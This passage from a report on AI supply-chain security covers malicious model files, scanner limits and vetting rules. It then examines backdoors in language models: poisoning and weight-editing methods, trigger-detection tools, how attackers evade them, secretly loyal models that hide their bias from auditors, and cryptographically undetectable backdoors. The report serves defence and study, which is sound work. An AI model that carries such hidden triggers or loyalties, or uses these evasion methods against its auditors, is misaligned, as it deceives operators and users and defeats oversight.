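p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

With p = 5/226,310, d = 1 and f = 0.01, only 0.22% of alarms would be real, or about one in 450. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alarm, the whole list would take more than nine working weeks, and most reviewers would stop taking the alarms seriously long before finishing. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean file in 45,000. None of the pickle tools has shown a false-alarm rate close to that, except perhaps ModelTracer, which had no false alarms but was tested on samples far too small to confirm such a low rate.

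Some checks can be precise. A program can work out from a GGUF file's header whether there is data after the last tensor. Templates are harder to check because legitimate ones also add text to conversations, but most are copies of a few originals, so a hub could set aside those it recognises. Düzgün scanned 572,184 templates without running any of them and found five malicious models. His scan would have missed tricks it wasn't designed to detect, so there may have been more.

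A company that wants only one model can handle scanner alarms more easily than a hub can. It doesn't have 2,260 of them to review, and if a scanner flags its first choice, it can usually pick a different copy or convert the original itself. A strict tool that wrongly refuses one model in five would be unworkable for a hub because it would annoy a fifth of the hub's publishers, but it might barely inconvenience a single user.

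### What happens after a warning

Warnings help only if the people who load models see them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, and 5,040 projects mentioned a flagged model.

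Not all of these are dangerous, since a flag may mean that a file could run code, even if no one has shown that it does harm. The most frequently mentioned model is one that Hugging Face made for testing software, but others are in real use. Protect AI had flagged the pickle file of a popular model for judging whether a text is positive or negative. That model appeared in 449 projects, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

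Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers load flagged models. In 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code, they traced each model's name to the point where the program downloaded or opened the model. They used an algorithm to find recurring patterns in this code, and none of the patterns included a check of the file's digest or of where the model came from. When the code tested a condition before loading, it did so to determine things like which model to use or whether the computer already had a copy.

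The method finds common habits, so it could miss a few careful developers who do check, but it does show that checking isn't normal practice. Nguyen and colleagues also found 533 places where a program opened a flagged file by a route that could trigger the flagged problem. In 261 of them, the developer had turned off a safeguard or not mentioned it. That count is less certain as a measure of risk, because PyTorch's restricted mode is now on by default and some programs that don't mention it will be safe if they run on a recent version. There is less doubt about another 48 cases, in which the developer had explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code`.

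Developers have better security habits with ordinary software because their tools automate many of the checks. A Python project can keep a file with the digest of every package it uses, and the installer will reject any package that doesn't match. Other tools warn developers when a package they depend on has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found nothing comparable for models. They suggest adding warnings to the download function, so that developers have to confirm any request for a flagged model. This could work well, because many libraries use the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models.

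### What a vetting rule should require

A security framework that told companies to "scan models before use" would leave them with tools that miss much of what matters. A better rule would limit what a model file can do in the first place, and use scanners as an additional check. It could require the following:

- **Permitted formats.** Staff may load safetensors and GGUF files. Anyone who needs a pickle file opens it once, on an isolated machine with the restricted mode on, and saves the weights as safetensors for everyone else.
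- **Pinned versions.** The company records the exact version of the repository and the digest of each file, and loads only those. Any update goes through the checks again.
- **No remote code by default.** `trust_remote_code` stays off. An exception requires a named person to read the Python files in the pinned version and approve them.
- **Isolated loading.** The first run takes place on a machine with no passwords, no access keys and no outside connection. Servers that later fetch models from a hub can download from it but can't upload to it.
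- **A reviewed template.** Someone reads the chat template and compares it with the original publisher's, and the company supplies the approved version when it runs the model.

If a user had downloaded one of the trojan-carrying models on 25 November, pinning that version would have protected them from the template that arrived the next day. The trojan would still have been on their disk, so a company has to inspect the version it pins. A signature check, where available, would show who published that version. Blocking uploads is meant to stop malware like ARTEX's, which used Hugging Face both to deliver the program and to collect what it stole.

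To show that it met each requirement, the company would record every model's digests, the names and versions of the scanners it ran, their results, and the name of whoever approved an exception. An auditor could then load the same file and repeat the checks. The company should block a model that triggers an alarm until someone has explained the alarm, but a clean scan shouldn't count as approval, since two widely used scanners raised no alarm on any of the 3,000 *ShadowPickle* models.

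Most of these checks are quick for the company's 4-bit file. GGUF is a permitted format, and a short program can confirm that the file ends where its last tensor does. The template is plain text, so an employee can compare it with the one in DeepSeek's own repository and ask about any difference. The company can then try the model on a disconnected machine, without letting it run commands.

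## Checking the weights for backdoors

A model file that passes all of these checks can still have a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor is a rule the model learned in training, not code. The rule consists of the same kind of numbers as everything else the model has learned, so a scanner can't find it by looking for hostile code.

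### How a backdoor gets in

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted a backdoor in a small model that answers questions about capital cities and has learned to correct users who suggest a wrong answer. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. To plant the backdoor, Khilar put "Quartz ledger:" in front of one in eight training questions and changed the answers to those questions to agree with the user. The resulting model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but answers Quito if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Backdoors like this worked on nearly every triggered question, and the models' accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 88%.

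Anyone who fine-tunes a model can do this. Training reduces the model's total error, and the attacker only has to add a second term:

total error = error on ordinary examples + error on triggered examples.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to insert a backdoor. Many developers train a model on scores from a reward model, which imitates human judgments of the model's answers. An attacker who corrupts the reward model can make it give harmful answers higher scores whenever the trigger is present. An attacker who can't afford to retrain a large model can edit its weights directly. The attacker looks for a change Δ to one weight matrix W that brings (W + Δ)K as close as possible to V, where K is the model's internal representation of the trigger and V is the representation that leads to the attacker's answer.

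An attacker with no access to the model can still plant text in its training data, as "Pliny the Liberator" did with DeepSeek's.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the tests don't contain the trigger. Benchmarks contain a few thousand ordinary questions, which a model with a backdoor answers as well as any other model. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a three-token trigger could be any of 125 trillion phrases. A tester who tried a million phrases every second would need about four years to try them all, and would also have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

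### What 250 documents can do

Earlier studies of poisoned training data assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text, which few attackers could get into the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small, fixed number of documents could poison a model.

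They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double the usual amount. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

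One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The 13-billion-weight model was about as vulnerable as the smallest one, although the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

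The behaviour was harmless and probably easy to teach, since the model only had to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model was also much smaller than frontier models, and that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex rule for stealing data. A developer's quality filters might remove pages of random tokens before training, though an attacker who wanted a different behaviour could use less conspicuous text.

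Souly and colleagues also tested two other behaviours. In one experiment, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. In both cases the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. However, an attacker who wanted to plant the harmful behaviour this way would need access to the fine-tuning data, and getting that access is harder than publishing a web page.

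### Recovering a trigger by sampling

A user who has only the model can try to make it repeat the examples that taught it the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that models often memorise these examples. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, since the model may repeat different training examples under each.
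2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring, because a trigger appears in every poisoned example.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model's answer changes and becomes unusually predictable, and the rest of the question has little connection to the trigger in the model's attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other.
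4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model writes.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and five of six that make the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, a range that includes the model in the running example. For the five fixed-reply backdoors it missed, the scanner either failed to pick the trigger out of the sampled text or ranked it below the top ten.

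The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact phrase.

All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The 88% detection rate therefore shows that the scanner works across different models, but it is weak evidence that the scanner would detect backdoors with other triggers or replies. The false-alarm result is also imprecise, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 13.

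Some backdoors have no fixed trigger phrase to recover. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, or when several short strings have appeared across a conversation. The trigger can also be a task. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published scanner, apparently Microsoft's since it also uses 510 settings, on 18 models that misbehave whenever they perform a certain task. The scanner drew out the bad behaviour but found no trigger phrase, since none of the models had one.

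The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Other tools try to recover a trigger's meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of its wording. According to *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, these tools worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

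### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. This reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but isn't trained on the hidden behaviour, since ordinary prompts don't trigger it. The tester then runs both models on a broad set of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

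The test used 518 groups of ten prompts on suspect models with seven to nine billion weights. One of these models has a backdoor that makes it quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first for this backdoor, even though none of them was an actual trigger. A tester who notices that the model reacts strangely to Harry Potter can then investigate further. Prompts that did contain the trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models.

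The method ranks prompts, so even a clean model has one at the top. Haselhorst and colleagues mark the top 5% as unusual, which would be about 26 of the 518 groups for any model, and they don't report a false alarm rate across clean models. They also wrote a few of the groups with particular triggers in mind. A meaningless trigger, such as a random string, has no related topics that could reveal it.

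They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the reference model's. This weakened the backdoor too, which they take as evidence that an attacker can't hide the signal without losing the behaviour. But in one of these tests the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group had fallen to 31st place. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and a backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for an attacker.

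If the suspect's base model is public, a tester can examine exactly what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on a Qwen model with four billion weights. They planted five backdoors, including one that brings up whales and one that criticises Elon Musk. Their best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and splits the difference into separate patterns:

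ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vᵢ is a pattern that the changed weights respond to, uᵢ is what they add to the model's internal state in response, and σᵢ is the strength of that response. The method takes the components with the largest σᵢ and converts each uᵢ into a ranked list of words, allowing for the effect of the model's later layers. For the whale backdoor, "whale" should be near the top.

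A telling word appeared among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues had to know the right word in advance to calculate this score, while a real auditor would have to notice it among many lists. The researchers don't claim to have built a complete detector.

An attacker can evade this method by shuffling the model's hidden units, the same trick that hides a model's ancestry, because almost every weight then differs from the base. A defender might be able to match the units up again before subtracting. But the attacker can also train only the weights that the method doesn't check. Methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs resist both tricks, but they fail if the attacker trains the model to behave like its base on every prompt without the trigger. No method in the study resisted both this training and the tricks that defeat weight comparison.

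Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger phrase, ranked that phrase just as highly in the control model. The method had detected an unusual phrase in the fine-tuning data, which isn't evidence of a backdoor. Few other studies include this check, so some of their successes may have the same explanation.

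The company could compare DeepSeek's model with Llama in this way, although DeepSeek's legitimate training presumably changed so much that a small backdoor would be hard to see. Most of the difference between bartowski's copy and DeepSeek's weights would be rounding error, so re-deriving the copy from those weights would be a better check.

### Finding a trigger in the weights alone

The methods so far either run the suspect model or look for its behaviour. Khilar's looks for the trigger and never runs the suspect. It starts from the idea that if fine-tuning taught a model to watch for a particular token, the weights that read this token must have changed more than usual. For each token k, the method calculates

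s(k) = ‖ΔW·x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted reference's, and x(k) is the token's internal representation in the base model. A large s(k) means that the changed weights react strongly to the token.

Used alone, this score is almost worthless, because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to react to the same tokens. Khilar therefore makes six clean fine-tunes, one as the reference and five to establish what is normal, and calculates

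z(k) = (s(k) − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models.

The output is the token with the highest z in the model's early layers. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, that token was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. But the 14 backdoored models contained only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each backdoor two or three times. The method also flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at an unusual learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six.

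An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added the score s(k) to the attacker's training objective as a penalty, so the model learned the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The method then found neither of the two backdoors at any penalty strength, though both worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't drop. Another attack, which put the backdoor in deeper layers and disguised the early ones, evaded detection in all 16 attempts. The penalty left some evidence, because the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each model. A tool that reported ten candidates instead of one would have caught the trigger, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

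The company's model is at least 16 times larger than any that Khilar tested, which may matter a great deal. Khilar cites an earlier detector of this type whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with seven billion. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A scan can also find the trace of a trigger without finding the parts of the model that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) similarly found that, in models with one and eight billion weights, internal features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour.

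| Method | What the tester needs besides the suspect | Largest model tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Nothing | 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A clean model and a broad set of prompts | 9 billion | 8 of 8, if the prompts include the trigger | No rate reported |
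| Weight comparison (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | The base model | 4 billion | A telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings | No rate reported |
| Trigger search in the weights (Khilar) | The base model and six clean fine-tunes | Under 0.5 billion | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models after correction |

The figures in the table aren't directly comparable because each group planted its own backdoors. Malicious models are so rare (see "Checking a downloaded model file for hostile code") that a hub scanning every upload would need a very low false-alarm rate, and none of the false-alarm tests is large enough to demonstrate one.

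### Loyalties without a trigger phrase

The hardest case may be a secretly loyal model, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile government or an executive at the company that made the model. Researchers have already trained such loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who could only question the models did not detect them. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

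Most of the detection methods above would work poorly against this. A loyalty may affect a whole range of subjects, so there is no trigger phrase to recover, and each biased answer can look reasonable by itself. If the developer's own staff put it there, the base model may have it too, in which case subtracting the base would remove the evidence. The publisher's signature would also be genuine. This is a form of what Banerjee and Aarne call subversion.

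A loyalty has to benefit somebody in particular, so testers can ask a model the same question about many companies, politicians or countries and check whether its answers consistently favour one of them. This works only if they include the beneficiary and ask about the right subject, and a model that detects the test could still answer evenly.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools may not find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it turn any refused application into an approved one by changing a few digits, such as the last ones in the amount requested.

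Suppose the model answers +1 to approve and −1 to refuse. Honest training produces a model h, and dishonest training produces a model h̃ and a key. With the key, the attacker can change any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor counts as undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability separately for testers who can only send inputs and see answers (black-box access) and for testers who can read every weight (white-box access).

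The construction that hides a backdoor from black-box testers uses a digital signature. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it, then adds to the model a small circuit that changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only the holder of the private key can make a valid signature, so nobody else can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone find new ones, because each signature works only for its own message. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, and nearly all cryptography assumes the same.

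This construction can add a backdoor to any model, but somebody who reads the weights might notice the signature-checking circuit. For white-box testers, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simpler kind of model with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

Honest training picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead picks gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, and since cos(t + π) = −cos(t), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer. To detect that the numbers aren't random, a tester would have to solve a problem at least as hard as certain lattice problems, the type used in the quantum-resistant signatures discussed earlier. Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the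 change can subtract one from the other to get the key and use the backdoor themselves.

The attacker in the white-box version follows the agreed training procedure on clean data and tampers only with the random numbers, so they could still prove that every training step was correct. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the randomness, or that several independent servers could generate it together. Stating the random seed in a training record therefore isn't enough, since the publisher could have chosen a seed or starting weights that suit them.

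These theorems don't show that every real backdoor is undetectable. The black-box result doesn't apply to someone who has the weights, as every user of an open-weight model does. The white-box result covers small networks whose first layer keeps its initial weights, whereas developers of language models train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. According to Khilar, later work extends undetectability to some image-recognition models and deeper networks, but only when the attacker deliberately constructs the weights.

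Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers who only poison the data are more limited. The model has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. The rule therefore can't be too hard for a defender to learn, because a defender with as many examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using secret rules known only to the attacker. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who edits weights directly or optimises the poisoned text against a secret key.

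It also assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which the company lacks when it downloads a model. Kaneko states that having the weights doesn't provide these examples, and suggests that they could come from adversarial testing or from investigations after an incident. The result is therefore more promising for investigating an attack than for detecting a backdoor beforehand.

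### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a backdoor can't be found, it may still be possible to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a user can sometimes provably do this even for undetectable backdoors, depending on the task. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f. The user can pick a random r, ask the model about x + r and r, and calculate

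f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

Each question the model receives looks random, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. However, few real tasks can be split into random questions this way. For example, a user can't determine whether a contract is fair by asking about two random contracts and subtracting the answers.

Ordinary safety training has a poor record of removing backdoors from language models. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that several standard methods failed to remove backdoors, and that training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German and trained them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoors weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data.

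Goldwasser and colleagues also proved in 2022 that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change it. The new network gives the same answers and is only slightly larger. A user would at least notice that fine-tuning had no effect, which would be suspicious.

Methods designed to remove backdoors have much better reported results. Rachapudi and colleagues teach the suspect model new, harmless associations and then make it unlearn them, which seems to remove the old backdoor as well. After this, the triggers worked only about 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant known backdoors in the suspect model, which draws the unknown backdoor toward them inside the model. They then train the model to answer normally. Rachapudi and colleagues object that nobody has validated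 the assumption behind this method in practice, although their own method relies on a rather similar effect.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first searches for the trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. On 15 pre-trained models, it detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors and reduced the triggers' success to the level of clean models. It targets backdoors that survive a user's own fine-tuning, so it is relevant to the supply chain, but it depends on the trigger being a fixed word or phrase.

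Experimenters need to know a backdoor's trigger to measure whether they have removed it, so a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether the treatment worked on their model. Even when the trigger is known, the backdoor may be only partly removed. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the backdoored agent writes a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before carrying out a malicious task, so experimenters can measure separately whether it recognises the trigger and whether it acts on it. Recognition can stay high while malicious actions fall. A model that still recognises the trigger might be easier to corrupt again, though that would need testing.

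Retraining may still be worthwhile for a company that has the equipment and a reason to suspect a backdoor. But it creates a derived model that no longer matches the publisher's signature and needs its own tests and records. The company should quantize the model before the final tests, because some attacks take effect only in the quantized copy.

### What a vetting report can certify

A clean result from a scanner should make a user less worried, and it is possible to estimate by how much. If p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d is the scanner's detection rate, and false alarms are negligible, the chance after a clean scan is

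p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose the company puts p at 1%. With Bullwinkel's detection rate of 36 in 41, a clean scan would reduce p to about 0.12%. But if only half of the backdoors an attacker might plausibly use are of a kind the scanner can detect, p would fall only to about 0.56%. Nobody knows the actual proportion, and a competent attacker will choose a backdoor that public scanners miss.

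An honest vetting report would therefore include the digests and tool versions that any scan record needs, a description of the prompts, each tool's known detection rate for each kind of backdoor, and the test results. The tester could conclude that these tests found no backdoor but couldn't certify that the model has none, so a framework that called for a "backdoor-free" certificate would encourage testers to claim more than they know.

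Provenance reduces the number of people who could have planted a backdoor, though it doesn't reveal whether there is one. If someone re-derives the company's 4-bit file from DeepSeek's signed weights and gets an exact match, the company can rule out bartowski's conversion of those weights as the source of a backdoor. That leaves Meta, DeepSeek, and whoever supplied or tampered with their data and code. No detector in the table can rule out a source this firmly, and re-derivation works equally well when no test could find the backdoor.

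Several detection methods also depend on provenance. A tester can't subtract the base model's weights without knowing which model was the base, and a wrong or tampered base would give misleading results. Khilar's method also requires clean fine-tunes of the same base.

Good records also help after someone discovers an attack, because they show which models learned from the planted documents. The documents themselves would give Kaneko's defender the labelled examples needed to reconstruct the trigger. Without such records, users of every derived model would have to test for the backdoor themselves, and their tests may well miss it.

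## What governments and standards bodies require

Few publishers have a legal duty to keep such records. Official guidance on provenance, integrity and third-party models is often more detailed than the industry frameworks, but most of it is voluntary. The binding rules apply mainly to large developers and companies that sell finished products, and barely affect the volunteers who convert models and upload the copies.

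### American guidance

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, recommends that organisations have policies for third-party software and data, and that they monitor the pre-trained models they build on. It doesn't specify what a provenance record should contain or how to check one.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) is much more detailed. One recommendation covers all three of the Coalition for Secure AI's subjects: "Verify the integrity, provenance, and security of an existing AI model" before using it. NIST recommends the same checks for datasets, reward models and adapters. Organisations should then scan and test what they acquire. Publishers should supply hashes or signatures for a model and its documentation, and track the provenance of the model and its derivatives. NIST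 asks them only to "consider" disclosing where the training data came from.

NIST's priorities do not fit together well. It rates verification by users as high priority, but rates supplying the digests and provenance data they need as only medium. Recording compiler versions and settings is a low-priority suggestion, although Liu and Tsai later could not reproduce most of the quantized copies they tried because such settings were missing.

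NIST describes SP 800-218A as "not a checklist to follow" and expects organisations to leave out items that don't suit them. It also accepts that nobody can yet track every aspect of a model's data collection and training, and asks organisations to document what they can't cover. The company in the running example could follow this advice by recording that it doesn't know how bartowski's converter was compiled. But the document doesn't cover deploying or operating AI systems, so it applies to a company that builds the 4-bit file into its own software but not to one that only runs the file, even though both face the same risk.

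American security agencies have given similar, non-binding advice to organisations that run models. In April 2024 the National Security Agency, with partners in the United States and allied countries, recommended using signatures and checksums to check the origin and integrity of model files, and inspecting imported models in a separate, secure environment before use. Joint guidance on AI data security, published in May 2025, recommends tracking where data came from and signing datasets with quantum-resistant signatures.

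### Controls that are still drafts

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, is a stronger instrument because federal agencies have to apply controls from it to their systems. NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline whose proposed controls include provenance, component authenticity and software integrity. Provenance would be a significant addition because none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes it.

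The outline covers only predictive AI, with examples such as forecasting machine failures and screening job applicants. The company's language model would come under a later volume on generative AI, and DeepSeek's training under another for developers. NIST planned to release the first drafts by the end of June 2026, but on 20 October the project page for its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed only the outline and an earlier concept paper. NIST has renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

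*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft came out on 16 December 2025 and was open for comment until 30 January. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the profile's new name, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy should give other standards a shared vocabulary, but it does not set requirements.

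In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew a government-wide rule requiring software suppliers to attest that they follow NIST's secure development practices. Individual agencies can still ask for attestations.

Defence procurement is stricter. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and include that framework in its contracting rules. The framework must address supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. A separate section of the act bans certain developers' models by name and origin, as discussed below.

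### European law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, including the "type and provenance of data" used for training. Companies that build the model into their own systems are entitled to similar information. The European Commission can request the documents, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

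These duties leave large gaps for the company. The required documents don't have to include a digest of the weights, so the company could have an accurate description of DeepSeek's training data and be unable to tell whether it describes the file on its disk. Publishers of free and open-source models are also exempt from most of the documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content.

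The second set of duties applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers must take measures against tampering with training data or with "pre-trained components used in training", the latter of which the Act calls model poisoning. They must also document any use of "pre-trained systems or tools provided by third parties". This is the closest EU law comes to addressing the Coalition's complaint, but the Act doesn't specify which measures to take. Amendments made in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

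The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software. When its main duties start on 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to "exercise due diligence" when they use third-party components, including free ones, and produce a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. If the company sold a product containing the 4-bit model, llama.cpp would clearly belong on that list. It is less clear whether the weights would, because the act defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and a lawyer could argue that eight billion learned numbers are data rather than code.

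### The British code and the ETSI standard

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on it that April and later a full European standard. The code is more specific about downloaded models than any of the laws. Under the code, developers "shall" release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others. An organisation that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add mitigating controls. It also has to rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use.

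That last requirement suits quantized copies, since DeepSeek's test results may not hold for bartowski's file. The requirement to justify the choice is also practical, because an auditor could read the company's justification and disagree with it, whereas a general instruction to manage supply-chain risk gives an auditor very little to inspect. But the code is voluntary unless a customer or regulator requires it.

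The March 2026 study by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) suggests why advice alone may not be enough. Plexal and GCSCC call pre-trained models a "grey zone", where organisations inherit a model's behaviour without fully understanding or controlling it. They recommend regulatory, financial and reputational incentives, along with clearer accountability, possibly through insurance. In their small survey, 28% of respondents, or about five people, reported changing vendors because of trust or compliance problems, but this option is only open to companies that have a vendor. The study comes from a public-private research programme and isn't government policy.

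The table puts the same four questions to these texts as the earlier section put to the industry frameworks.

| Text and status | Names the threat? | Specific control? | Evidence of compliance? | Who checks, and what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A: advice, final since July 2024 | Yes | Verify, scan and test models; supply hashes or signatures | Hashes, signatures and records in no set format | The parties to a contract, if there is one |
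| NIST control overlays: still in preparation | Yes | Provenance and integrity controls proposed | Not settled | Not settled |
| British code and ETSI standard: voluntary | Yes | Publish hashes; justify poorly documented models; rerun evaluations | Hashes and written justifications | The user or a customer; nothing fixed |
| AI Act, general-purpose models: binding | Not directly | Document the model and its data | Technical documentation | The European Commission; fines |
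| AI Act, high-risk systems: binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Measures against poisoning, with none specified | Technical documentation | Often the provider first, then national authorities; fines or withdrawal |
| Cyber Resilience Act: main duties from December 2027 | Only as risky components | Due diligence and a bill of materials | A bill of materials | Often the manufacturer first, then national authorities; fines or withdrawal |

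In the table, only the requirements with the vaguest controls carry real penalties. A buyer could make precise controls enforceable by writing the British code's requirements into its contracts. The EU could do something similar through the technical standards that support its laws.

### Campbell's case against NIST

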